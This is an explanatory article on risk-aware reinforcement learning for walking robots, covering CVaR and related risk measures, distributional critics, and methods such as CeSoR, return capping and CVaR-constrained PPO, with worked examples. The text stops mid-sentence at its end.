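# Risk-aware reinforcement learning for locomotion: how failures are reduced and how the reduction is measured

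## Why is a good average not enough for a robot that can fall?

Reinforcement learning usually trains a walking robot to maximise its average score. That average can be high over a thousand runs even if the robot falls in some of them, and a fall can break the hardware or end the mission. Risk-aware reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training machines to act in such cases, where bad outcomes matter more than the average suggests.

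### A walking robot in the terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. The learner, called the *agent*, interacts with a system called the *environment*. At each step the agent observes the environment's state, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, nobody shows the agent the right action. It has to learn from the rewards alone, and these may come long after the actions that led to them. For example, a robot that trips may have misplaced a foot several steps earlier.

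*Walker2D*, a standard test task in the free software library Gymnasium, illustrates these terms. The agent controls a simulated figure with a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, which can move only forwards, backwards, up and down. At each step, it observes 17 numbers (the height and tilt of the torso, the joint angles, and the velocities of all of these) and applies six torques, one for each joint. It then earns 1 point for being upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for effort. An *episode* is one run of the task. It ends if the torso drops below a height of 0.8, rises above 2.0 or tilts by more than 1 radian (about 57 degrees). Otherwise, it ends after 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time.

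The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode. A walker that moves at 3 metres per second for all 1,000 steps collects about 4,000 points. If it falls at step 200, it collects about 800, which is less than the roughly 1,000 it would have collected by standing still. There is no separate penalty for falling, so a fall only removes the reward the walker would have collected afterwards. A fall at step 990 therefore lowers the return by just 1%, though on a real robot it would do as much damage as an early one.

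Many algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is reduced to about 37% of its original size. The *value function* gives the return that the agent can expect from a given state onwards. This can differ sharply from the immediate reward. For example, a walker that has tilted to 0.95 radians and is still toppling receives its usual upright bonus, but the value of its state is close to zero.

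Four-legged robots fit the same scheme. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) train a simulated robot that observes its own velocities, its joint positions, the direction of gravity, its previous action and the velocity an operator has commanded. Its actions are target positions for the joints. The reward is mostly for matching the commanded velocity, with deductions for tilting, bouncing and using large torques. It also has no term for a fall itself.

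Experimenters must therefore decide separately what counts as a failure, and their definitions differ. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026), from ANYbotics, a Zürich company that develops the four-legged robot ANYmal, uses two definitions. In its rough-terrain simulations, an episode fails if the torso touches something with a force above 1 newton, roughly the weight of a 100-gram object, and succeeds if it reaches the 40-second time limit. In its stair-climbing simulations, running out of time is a failure, so a robot that stood still throughout would succeed on rough terrain but fail on stairs. The *failure rate* is the share of episodes that fail under the experimenter's chosen definition.

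### What the average hides

An ordinary agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many episodes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, presents this as the principle of maximum expected utility. An agent trained this way is called *risk-agnostic* or, in many papers, risk-neutral. It treats a policy that always scores 95 points as equal to one whose scores vary but average 95.

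Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that where risk matters, there is little reason beyond mathematical convenience to judge a robot by its average outcome. They ask whether a passenger would be happy to ride in a self-driving car after hearing that its "average behavior" is not to crash. Planning only for the worst case doesn't work either, because a car whose only goal is never to crash would stay in the garage, and a walking robot whose only goal is never to fall would stand still. A useful measure of risk has to lie somewhere between the average and the worst case.

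The problem remains even though walking robots have improved greatly. Ovinnikov and colleagues observe in their 2026 paper that rare but consequential failures, such as lower-leg collisions and loss of balance, can persist in policies whose average performance is high. They attribute this partly to the usual training schedule, which gives the robot harder terrain as its average performance improves. Two kinds of terrain with similar average success can therefore get similar amounts of practice, even if one produces far worse accidents. The paper comes from a manufacturer in the field, and the company's hardware trials, on robots with production software, recorded lower-leg collisions.

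### The return distribution and its worst part

A policy's return varies from run to run because the starting position, the ground and the sensor noise vary. The *return distribution* describes how likely each return is. An agent is *risk-aware* if its training or its choice of actions uses more than the average of this distribution. It is *risk-averse* if it gives extra weight to the bad outcomes, and *risk-seeking* if it gives extra weight to the good ones.

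Quantiles are the usual way to describe such a distribution. The 10% quantile, for instance, is the return that the worst tenth of episodes do not exceed. *Value at risk*, a term from finance, is another name for a quantile of this kind:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R) = \inf\{\eta : P(R \le \eta) \ge \alpha\}$$

Here R is the return and α is a fraction between 0 and 1. In words, value at risk is the lowest threshold η such that at least a fraction α of episodes end at or below it. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average return over that worst fraction:

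$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(R)\,du$$

With α = 0.1 and 1,000 recorded episodes, the estimate is simple: sort the returns and average the lowest 100. Zeng and Dixit use an equivalent form that needs no sorting:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \sup_\eta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\eta - \frac{\max(\eta - R,\,0)}{\alpha}\right]$$

To calculate the CVaR, one takes each possible threshold η, works out how far returns fall short of it on average, divides that shortfall by α and subtracts the result from η. The highest value this gives is the CVaR, and the threshold that produces it is the value at risk.

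Suppose a robot can use either of two gaits and earns 0 points in any episode where it falls. Gait A is fast and earns 100 points when the robot stays up, but the robot falls in 5% of episodes. Gait B is slower and earns 90 points, but the robot falls in only 0.5% of episodes. The averages are 95 for A and 89.55 for B, so a risk-agnostic agent picks A.

CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average return over the worst tenth of episodes. For A, these are the 5% that end in a fall and another 5% that earn 100, which gives an average of 50. For B, they are the 0.5% that end in a fall and 9.5% that earn 90, which gives 85.5, so B now ranks well above A.

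| α | CVaR of gait A | CVaR of gait B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 95 | 89.55 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 89.1 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 85.5 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 81 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 45 |

The two gaits have the same CVaR at α = 0.455. A more cautious agent, which uses a smaller α, prefers B. At α = 0.005, however, both gaits score 0 because the worst 0.5% of episodes are all falls under either one. CVaR at a very small α can therefore fail to distinguish a gait that falls often from one that rarely does.

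Value at risk would not have revealed the problem here. At α = 0.1 it is 100 for A and 90 for B, because A falls in less than a tenth of its episodes and the quantile lies above those falls. Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example using costs, where lower is better. One option costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The other costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. Value at risk at the 0.3 level is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimised it would choose the option with a 20% chance of costing ten billion. CVaR gives the sensible answer because it averages over everything beyond the quantile. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank regulation, also replaced value at risk with CVaR for assessing market risk.

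Another popular fix, adding a penalty for variance, can favor a controller that is never better and sometimes worse. In an example from the same paper, one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 under four equally likely disturbances, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 under the same disturbances. The first controller's costs are more spread out, so its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second, and a robot minimizing that sum would pick the second. CVaR cannot make this mistake, and it belongs to a wider class of measures, built from distortion functions that reweight the quantiles, which Majumdar and Pavone recommend for robots in general.

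Another option is to keep the average and penalise falls. In the two-gait example, the plain average would also favour B if a fall earned less than about −121 points instead of 0. This is a reasonable solution when the engineer knows how bad a fall is and can state it in the same units as the reward. But the −121 threshold depends on the speeds and fall rates of these particular gaits, which nobody knows before training. *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2023) adds that the parts of a reward interact, so a large torque penalty, for example, can stop the agent from ever discovering that following the commanded velocity earns reward. Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting costs until the behaviour looks right can turn into "cost function hacking". CVaR also requires the engineer to choose a number, α, but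 α has a plain meaning that carries over from one task to another.

### Which way α points

From here on, α is the fraction of worst outcomes included in the average. A smaller α means more caution, and α = 1 gives the plain average used by a risk-agnostic agent. Zeng and Dixit use the same convention, but not all papers do, so it is easy to get the direction wrong when comparing numbers across papers.

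Schneider and colleagues use β as the risk parameter for two different measures. With CVaR, β = 1 is neutral and smaller values are more cautious. With the Wang metric, β = 0 is neutral, positive values (including 1) are cautious and negative values are risk-seeking. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, call α both a "confidence level" and a "risk level". At one point they describe an agent with α = 0.25 as having a higher risk level than one with α = 0.5, although by their own formula it is more cautious.

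Papers also differ on whether higher values are better. Ovinnikov and colleagues apply CVaR to a safety cost, so their bad outcomes lie in the upper tail, and their α of 0.05 refers to the highest 5% of predicted costs. Finance and engineering texts often label the same 5% tail "95%". The safest way to interpret the parameter is to find which value gives the plain average and whether raising or lowering it from there adds caution.

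### Two kinds of uncertainty under one name

In the two-gait example, the chances of falling were known. A real robot may fall because the world is random or because it has reached a place unlike anything in its training, and the literature uses the word "risk" for both. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness that remains however much the agent learns. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks with experience. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) illustrates the difference with an agent that plays an arcade game its designer could not know in advance. The agent's uncertainty about how the game works is epistemic, since playing will resolve it. If the game is Tetris, uncertainty about the shape of each new piece is aleatoric and remains however long the agent plays.

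The survey *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes dangers by whether an agent could avoid them once it fully understood its environment. A robot can learn to walk around a hole that is always in the same place, but it can't avoid a sudden gust of wind this way.

The difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters because a learned return distribution mostly captures the aleatoric kind. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) make this point about risk-sensitive methods generally in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, and argue that an agent's epistemic uncertainty should rise in environments very different from those it trained in. Using CVaR does not by itself make this happen. A robot trained only on dry floors may predict high and reliable returns on its first step onto ice, and the CVaR of that prediction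 would be wrongly high too. Schubert and colleagues respond by lowering α in states the agent has seldom visited, which treats unfamiliarity as a form of risk.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends partly on how the engineer sets up training. In their simulations, Schubert and colleagues randomly change the friction of the feet and the mass of the torso by up to 20% in each episode, and the agent observes neither. The friction of a real floor is fixed, and a robot new to that floor lacks information about it. Randomising friction in training turns it into a source of chance, so its effects enter the return distribution. This practice, called domain randomisation, covers only the range of conditions that engineers thought to include.

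CVaR offers some limited protection against ignorance. Majumdar and Pavone explain that risk measures of its class equal the ordinary average under the least favourable of a set of possible probability distributions. For CVaR, the set allows any outcome to become up to 1/α times as likely. With α = 0.1, falls can become ten times as likely, so gait A would fall in half its episodes and average 50, and gait B would fall in 5% and average 85.5. These averages are the CVaR figures in the table. An agent that maximises CVaR is in effect optimising for a world in which its known accidents are more frequent. This doesn't protect it against an accident that never occurred in training, because the estimated probability of that accident is zero and multiplying it by ten leaves it at zero.

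## How is an agent trained to weigh its worst outcomes?

CVaR scores a finished policy, but training must also determine which of the thousands of actions behind its returns should become more likely and which less likely. One approach has the agent predict its whole return distribution and choose actions using a risk-averse measure of that distribution. Another updates the policy directly using its worst episodes. A third still maximises the average return but penalises the policy if its worst episodes are too poor.

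### Learning a distribution instead of an average

Algorithms for walking robots usually train two neural networks together. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* predicts the return that follows from a state, or from a state and an action, and the training algorithm uses these predictions to determine which actions to encourage. An ordinary critic outputs only the expected return, whereas a *distributional critic* can output N numbers, θ₁ to θ_N, which estimate evenly spaced quantiles of the return. With N = 20, θ₁ estimates the 2.5% quantile, θ₂ the 7.5% quantile, and so on up to 97.5%.

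The critic can learn these numbers by *quantile regression*, which penalises high guesses and low guesses at different rates. For a quantile level τ, a guess q and an observed return Z, the loss is

$$\ell_\tau(q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(Z-q) & \text{if } Z>q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-Z) & \text{if } Z\le q\end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.1, a guess that is 10 points too high gives a loss of 9, while a guess that is 10 points too low gives a loss of 1, so the best guess is low in the distribution. Raising the guess q slightly reduces the loss by τ per point when the return is above q and increases it by 1 − τ per point when the return is below. These effects balance when a fraction τ of returns is at or below q, which makes q the τ-quantile.

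This method assumes no particular shape for the distribution. In *DSAC*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2020) prefer it to the bell curve used in earlier work, because a bell curve can miss lopsided or heavy tails. A walker's returns may well be lopsided, with most episodes having similar returns and a small group of early falls having much lower ones.

Waiting for every episode to finish would be slow, so the critic learns from its own later predictions. If an agent in state s takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, where it takes action a′, the return distributions should satisfy

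$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=} r+\gamma\,Z(s',a')$$

where the D means that both sides have the same distribution. Suppose the reward is 4, γ is 0.99 and the critic predicts quantiles of 0, 300 and 350 for the next state. The targets for the present state are then 4, 301 and 350.5. Training compares every predicted quantile with every target and adjusts the network to reduce the total loss.

The number of quantiles limits how rare a fall the critic can represent. In the two-gait example, gait A earns 100 points but falls in 5% of episodes, and gait B earns 90 but falls in 0.5%. A perfectly trained critic with 20 quantiles would represent A as one value of 0 and nineteen of 100. The lowest two values average 50, which is the correct CVaR at α = 0.1. The same critic would represent B as twenty values of 90, omitting its falls, and would estimate its CVaR as 90 instead of 85.5. The critic would need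 about 100 evenly spaced quantiles to represent B's falls at all.

### Reading the distribution cautiously

Once the critic has a distribution, a *distortion function* g turns it into a single risk-adjusted value. The function rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1, and its increments are the weights on the quantiles:

$$\rho_g(Z)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[g\!\left(\tfrac{k}{N}\right)-g\!\left(\tfrac{k-1}{N}\right)\right]\theta_k$$

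Setting g(τ) = τ gives every quantile the same weight and returns the plain average. The two distortions that matter most for walking robots are

$$g_{\mathrm{CVaR}}(\tau)=\min\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\alpha},\,1\right),\qquad g_{\mathrm{Wang}}(\tau)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)+\beta\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal (bell) curve. The Wang distortion finds where τ falls on that curve, shifts it by β and converts it back. A positive β moves weight towards bad outcomes, although Schneider and colleagues label −1.5 as the averse setting in their table of hardware results.

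With only four quantiles, one for each quarter of the returns, the weights are as follows.

| Quarter of returns | Plain average | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.25 | Wang, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 25% | 50% | 100% | 53% |
| Second worst | 25% | 50% | 0% | 24% |
| Second best | 25% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Best | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

CVaR gives no weight to outcomes above its cut-off, while Wang gives a little weight even to the best quarter. This difference can decide whether an agent learns its task at all. Ma and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to reach a goal near a zone where it risked random penalties. The risk-agnostic agent had an average return of −442 and a CVaR at α = 0.1 of −813. The agent trained to maximise that same CVaR did worse on both measures, scoring −920 and −1,623. Wang with β = 0.75 scored −384 and −651, the best of the six settings on both.

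Ma and colleagues explain that the stricter objective hindered exploration because it put too little weight on the larger rewards. The results partly support this explanation. When a simple moving dot replaced the ant, training at α = 0.1 gave the best worst-case outcomes of any setting, so the difficulty seems to come from learning to walk and to be careful at the same time. But each setting had only five training runs, and the α = 0.1 runs differed widely.

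### Where caution enters DSAC

DSAC, or distributional soft actor-critic, extends an algorithm called soft actor-critic, which pays the agent a bonus for varying its actions so that it keeps exploring. The size of the bonus depends on the *entropy* of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are. For each quantile level τᵢ, DSAC's critic learns towards the target

$$r+\gamma\left[\min_{k=1,2} Z_{\tau_i}(s',a';\theta_k)-c\,\log\pi(a'\mid s')\right]$$

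Here π(a′ | s′) is the probability of the next action and c sets the size of the bonus. (Ma and colleagues write c as α, which is unrelated to the risk level.) The algorithm uses two critics and takes the lower of their predictions at each quantile, because critics of this kind tend to overestimate. The risk-agnostic version does this too.

For the risk-aware version, Ma and colleagues split the prediction into a distribution of rewards, Z_R, and a distribution of entropy bonuses, Z_H. The actor then learns to minimise

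$$\mathbb{E}\left[c\log\pi(a\mid s)-c\,\mathbb{E}[Z_H(s,a)]-\rho_g\big(Z_R(s,a)\big)\right]$$

The distortion applies only to the rewards, while the exploration bonus is averaged as usual. The critic learns the undistorted distribution. The actor applies the distortion when it uses that distribution to rate an action, so an action with a high average but very bad worst outcomes gets a lower rating than its average alone would give it.

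An agent trained like this has a fixed sensitivity to risk. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) extends DSAC to learn a wide range of risk sensitivities at once, so an operator can change the risk parameter without retraining.

### Where caution enters distributional PPO

Schneider and colleagues built on a different algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), because DSAC failed to learn a proper gait in their setup. PPO is the standard choice for legged robots. It runs the current policy for a while and estimates each action's *advantage*, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than the critic predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update.

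In distributional PPO, the critic predicts quantiles for each state. Its training targets start from the predicted distribution at the end of a stretch of experience and work backwards, discounting and adding the reward at each step. Instead of the quantile regression loss, the network minimises the *energy distance* between its predictions θ and the targets y:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}|\theta_i-y_j|-\mathbb{E}|y_i-y_j|-\mathbb{E}|\theta_i-\theta_j|$$

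This is zero only when the two sets of values have the same distribution. Schneider and colleagues then compute the risk-adjusted value V_β(s) of each state with the distortion formula and put it where PPO would use the expected return:

$$A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}(\lambda\gamma)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_\beta(s_{t+1})-V_\beta(s_t)$$

T is the length of the stretch, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the estimate relies on rewards the robot actually received.

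Suppose a robot in front of a high step can stand still for a certain 20 points or start to climb. If it starts to climb, it earns 40 points with probability 0.6 and falls, earning 0 points, with probability 0.4. This example ignores discounting and the reward for the first movement. A risk-agnostic agent uses the average after starting to climb, which is 24, so δ is 24 − 20 = +4 and PPO makes climbing more likely. With the same reward function, an agent that uses the CVaR at α = 0.5 gets a value of only 8, so δ is 8 − 20 = −12 and PPO makes climbing less likely.

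The setting of λ affects how cautious the agent becomes. If λ were 1 and the stretch covered the whole episode, all the intermediate values of V_β would cancel, leaving the ordinary return minus a baseline that doesn't depend on the action and so has no effect on the average update. The risk measure works here because the algorithm relies partly on predicted values instead of complete returns. Agents trained with the same β but a different λ may therefore differ in caution.

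The policy also receives β as an input. During training, each simulated robot gets a random β along with its commanded velocity, so a single network learns the whole range from risk-seeking to risk-averse behavior. Schneider and colleagues used values from −1.5 to 1.5 for Wang and from 0 to 1 for CVaR. The CVaR version trained less well. They suggest this may be because CVaR disregards part of the distribution.

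### Learning directly from the worst episodes

A distributional critic is not strictly necessary. A *policy gradient* method runs a batch of episodes and shifts the policy's parameters to make the actions in the better episodes more likely. To maximise CVaR instead of the average, one can restrict this to the worst episodes. Given N episodes with returns R₁ to R_N, and with q̂ as the α-quantile of those returns, the estimated gradient is

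$$\nabla J_\alpha\approx\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[R_i\le\hat q\,]\,(R_i-\hat q)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

The indicator **1**[·] is 1 for episodes in the worst fraction α and 0 for all others. For those worst episodes, Rᵢ − q̂ is negative or zero, so the update discourages their actions in proportion to how far Rᵢ falls below q̂.

This wastes a fraction 1 − α of the data. With α = 0.05, only 20 of 400 episodes are used. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) also identifies a less obvious fault, "blindness to success", in which an agent that discards its best episodes may lose the only evidence that a safer strategy exists.

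Their example is a maze in which the agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, up to 32. A short path to the goal crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes, and the guard deducts a random number of points, averaging 32. The long path avoids the zone and has the better CVaR, although the short path has the better average score. At α = 0.05, training uses only the worst 5% of episodes in a batch, which are usually those in which the agent met a guard or never reached the goal. Episodes in which the agent happened to take the long path score too high to be included, so it never learns to take that path.

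Learning can also stop completely. If all the worst episodes have the same return, Rᵢ − q̂ is zero for each of them and the gradient vanishes. In the maze, as many as 90% of episodes under one policy reached neither the goal nor the guard and so had identical low returns. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if the worst fraction β of a policy's returns are all equal, with β larger than α (this β is unrelated to Wang's), the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

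$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

For a million updates with N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, that is less than one in ten million. Exact ties should be rarer in walking tasks, because a robot that falls later has usually collected more reward. Information from good episodes is still lost.

### Harder conditions, mixed policies and capped returns

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, is based on the observation that an episode can go badly because conditions were hard or because the agent acted badly. A cautious agent should practise in hard conditions but still learn from its best actions there.

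CeSoR therefore begins with the plain average and tightens the risk level gradually. At update m of M, it uses

$$\alpha'=\max\!\left(\alpha,\;1-(1-\alpha)\frac{m}{\rho M}\right)$$

where ρ is the fraction of training over which the tightening takes place. With a target of α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.8, for example, the optimiser would still use the worst 41% of episodes halfway through training, so it would have had time to learn from successes.

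The other half of CeSoR is *cross-entropy sampling*, which makes the conditions that produced the worst returns more frequent in later batches. The algorithm then reweights the episodes to correct for the changed frequencies. If a guard is present in 20% of real episodes but in 80% of practice episodes, each practice episode with a guard gets a weight of 1/4 and each one without a guard gets a weight of 4. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if one could sample exactly from the worst fraction α, the variance of the gradient estimate would shrink by at least a factor of α, which would make up for the discarded data.

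CeSoR only works if the experimenter can control some of the conditions. This is not much of a problem in simulated locomotion, where engineers already vary friction and body mass at random. CeSoR helps less when bad outcomes come from things the experimenter does not control.

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Return Capping* that, under the gradual schedule, an agent that starts with the best average policy may get stuck there if the best cautious policy is very different. They also discuss a 2024 method by Luo and colleagues that mixes a risk-agnostic policy with a risk-averse one, which helps most when the two policies would act alike in large parts of the environment. A walking robot might meet this condition if caution changed its gait only near obstacles, but not if it changed its gait everywhere.

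Mead and colleagues propose keeping every episode but capping the returns of good ones. Their agent maximises the average of min(R, C), where R is an episode's return and C is the cap. They prove that if C equals the value at risk of the policy with the best possible CVaR, any policy that maximises this capped average also maximises CVaR. This holds because the worst fraction α of episodes can contribute at most α times the best achievable CVaR, the remaining episodes can contribute at most C each, and only a policy with the best CVaR reaches both limits.

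In the two-gait example with α = 0.1, gait B is the better choice and its value at risk is 90. With the cap at 90, A averages 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 and B averages 0.995 × 90 = 89.55. The cap removes A's speed advantage, so the averages differ only because A falls more often.

Nobody knows the right cap before training, so the algorithm estimates it as it goes along:

$$C_k=C_{k-1}+\eta\left(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(\pi_{k-1})-C_{k-1}\right)$$

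where π is the policy at each update and η is a step size. Early in training this estimate may be so low that nearly every episode reaches it, which would again leave nothing to learn from. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum cap slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. For Walker2D, that would be a little over the 1,000 points or so that a figure earns by standing still.

They report that capping consistently outperformed the baselines in their tests, which included a betting game, a car choosing between roads and the guarded maze. However, Zeng and Dixit found that on a simulated four-legged robot, return capping and distributional PPO both tended to learn less from successes than a method that keeps the average in its objective.

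### An average with a floor under it

The method Zeng and Dixit favour maximises the average return subject to a minimum CVaR:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)\ge b$$

A fixed floor b has a simple meaning, because a policy that meets it can return less than b in at most a fraction α of episodes. To enforce the floor during training, Zeng and Dixit combine it with the average in a single expression, called a *Lagrangian*:

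$$L=-\mathbb{E}[R]+\lambda\left(b-\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-R,\,0)\big]\right)$$

The multiplier λ (unrelated to the λ in the advantage formula) sets how heavily L penalizes a CVaR below the floor, and η is a running estimate of the value at risk. Training adjusts the policy and η to reduce L. It raises λ, up to a set maximum, when the CVaR is below the floor and lowers λ when the CVaR is above the floor.

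The effect on learning is easiest to see in the score that each episode receives:

$$R-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\max(\eta-R,\,0)$$

With α = 0.25, λ = 0.5 and η = 20, an episode with a return of 30 keeps its score of 30, while one with a return of 10 gets a score of −10. Bad episodes count for more, but the agent still learns from good ones.

Updating a policy directly with these scores is fragile, especially when α is small and the factor λ/α is large. Zeng and Dixit therefore use PPO's usual clipped objective for the average and add a clipped penalty for the tail:

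$$\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(w\,x,\;(1+\delta)\,x\big)\right],\qquad x=\max(\eta-\tilde R,\,0)$$

Here w is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and δ sets the clip's limit. The clip keeps the penalty to at most 1 + δ times the shortfall x, however much more likely the new policy makes the action. As printed, the formula does not similarly limit how far one update can lower the action's probability. A simpler version without the clip or the shortened returns described next was unstable in the paper's training runs and converged more slowly.

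The symbol R̃ stands for an estimated return. Zeng and Dixit train 2,048 simulated robots in parallel, and waiting for all of them to finish would be inefficient. They add up the discounted rewards over a short stretch of T steps and let the critic fill in the rest:

$$\tilde R=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^T V(s_T)$$

This saves time but makes the measurement of risk less accurate. V is an average, so it replaces the variation in returns after step T with a single expected value. Even with a perfect critic, the estimated returns would be less spread out than the true ones, and their CVaR would be at least as good as the true CVaR and usually better. For example, a 5% chance of falling later in the episode would appear in the data as a small but certain reduction in return.

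The floor moves as well. Zeng and Dixit set it to a running average of the policy's own value at risk:

$$b_t=0.3\,\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha+0.7\,b_{t-1}$$

Since value at risk is never below CVaR, this keeps the floor above the policy's current CVaR most of the time, and the penalty stays active. It also means b is no longer a safety standard fixed in advance. If the penalty keeps λ at its maximum, the agent is in effect maximising the average return plus λ times the CVaR. That is a reasonable goal, but it doesn't guarantee any particular minimum.

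### Why caution at every step can fail over a whole episode

DSAC and distributional PPO apply their risk measure again in each state. An agent that always considers the worst outcomes from its current state does not necessarily achieve the best results in its worst episodes.

Let α = 0.75, and suppose an episode starts with a fair coin toss. Tails ends the episode with a return of 0, while heads lets the agent choose between a sure 4 points and a gamble that gives 2 or 10 with equal probability. At the moment of choice, the CVaR of the gamble is (0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 10) / 0.75 = 4.67, so an agent that applies CVaR in each state takes the gamble.

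Over the whole episode, the gamble gives a return of 0 with probability 0.5, 2 with probability 0.25, and 10 with probability 0.25. The worst 75% of episodes are those with a return of 0 or 2.

| Choice after heads | CVaR at the moment of choice | CVaR over the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 4 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Gamble on 2 or 10 | 4.67 | 0.67 |

The agent has chosen the option with half the episode CVaR of the other. Half of all episodes go badly before reaching the choice, and they make up most of the worst 75% that CVaR counts. The rest of that 75% is the worse half of the episodes that do reach the choice. In those episodes, the option the agent rejected returns a sure 4, while the one it chose returns 2.

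The error can also make the agent too cautious. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) gives an example that works with the following numbers. With α = 0.2, an episode ends at once with 1 point with probability 0.7. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a sure 0.01 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. At the moment of choice, the worst 20% of the gamble's outcomes are all 0, so the cautious agent takes the 0.01, and its episode CVaR is 0.01. If it had gambled, only 9% of episodes would have ended at 0, and the CVaR would have been 0.55.

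Using a fixed α in every state therefore makes the agent take too much risk after good luck in the coin example and too little after bad luck in Lim and Malik's example. Economists and engineers call this *time inconsistency*. The CVaR of the whole episode's return is the *static* CVaR. The *dynamic* CVaR applies the measure at each step to the next reward plus the dynamic CVaR of everything after it. It is consistent over time but hard to interpret, because it takes the worst fraction of the worst fraction at each step. Lim and Malik prove that the usual rule for distributional critics, choosing the action with the highest CVaR in each state, can miss the best policy under both definitions.

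CVaR policy gradients, return capping and the CVaR floor all score returns from the start of an episode, so they target the static measure. They can still miss the best policy if the agent does not observe how much reward it has collected so far in the episode. Mead and colleagues therefore add this total to the agent's observations. Zeng and Dixit's robot does not observe its past rewards, so it can only learn the best policy among those that do not depend on them.

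### Keeping track of the episode so far

Lim and Malik's solution for distributional critics is to carry a threshold through the episode. The agent starts with s equal to the α-quantile of the return it expects. After each reward r, it updates the threshold to (s − r)/γ, which is what it still needs to earn. It then picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall:

$$\arg\max_a\;-\mathbb{E}\big[\max(s-Z(x,a),\,0)\big]$$

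where x is the current state. In the coin example, the 75% quantile under the better policy is 4. After heads, the agent still needs 4 points. The sure 4 has no shortfall, while the gamble falls short by 2 half of the time, so the agent takes the sure 4. In the other example the threshold is 1, and the gamble's expected shortfall is 0.3 against 0.99 for the sure 0.01, so the agent gambles.

The threshold is a problem because it comes from the policy the agent is still learning. Suppose the agent in the second example has so far always taken the sure 0.01. The 20% quantile of its returns is then 0.01. The sure option never falls short of that threshold and the gamble sometimes does, so the agent keeps taking the sure option. Lim and Malik show that the best policy is stable under their rule in certain cases, but they leave open whether learning always reaches it.

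In their experiments, the threshold method did better than the per-state rule. In a task with three decisions between a risky and a safer reward, the per-state rule was too conservative at its last decision for values of α between about 0.63 and 0.83. In the video game *Asterix*, with α = 0.25, agents trained with the per-state rule had a worse CVaR than agents given risk-agnostic training, while those trained with the threshold method had a better one. That comparison used three training runs, each with 100 test episodes. Mead and colleagues note that the threshold method did poorly against policy gradients in Luo and colleagues' tests.

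The idea extends to *spectral risk measures*, which weight the quantiles by any function that never gives a better outcome more weight than a worse one. CVaR and Wang both belong to this family, as does a mixture of CVaR and the plain average. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) presents a distributional algorithm with convergence guarantees for static spectral risk measures. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) follows with an actor-critic version that can handle the continuous actions robots need.

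The actor-critic version adds two numbers to the agent's observations: the discounted reward so far, S, and the current discount factor, c. Training alternates between two stages. One uses the predicted return distribution at the start of the episode to build a function h that scores complete returns. The other trains the actor to maximise the average of h(S + cG), where G is the return still to come. For CVaR, the scoring function is

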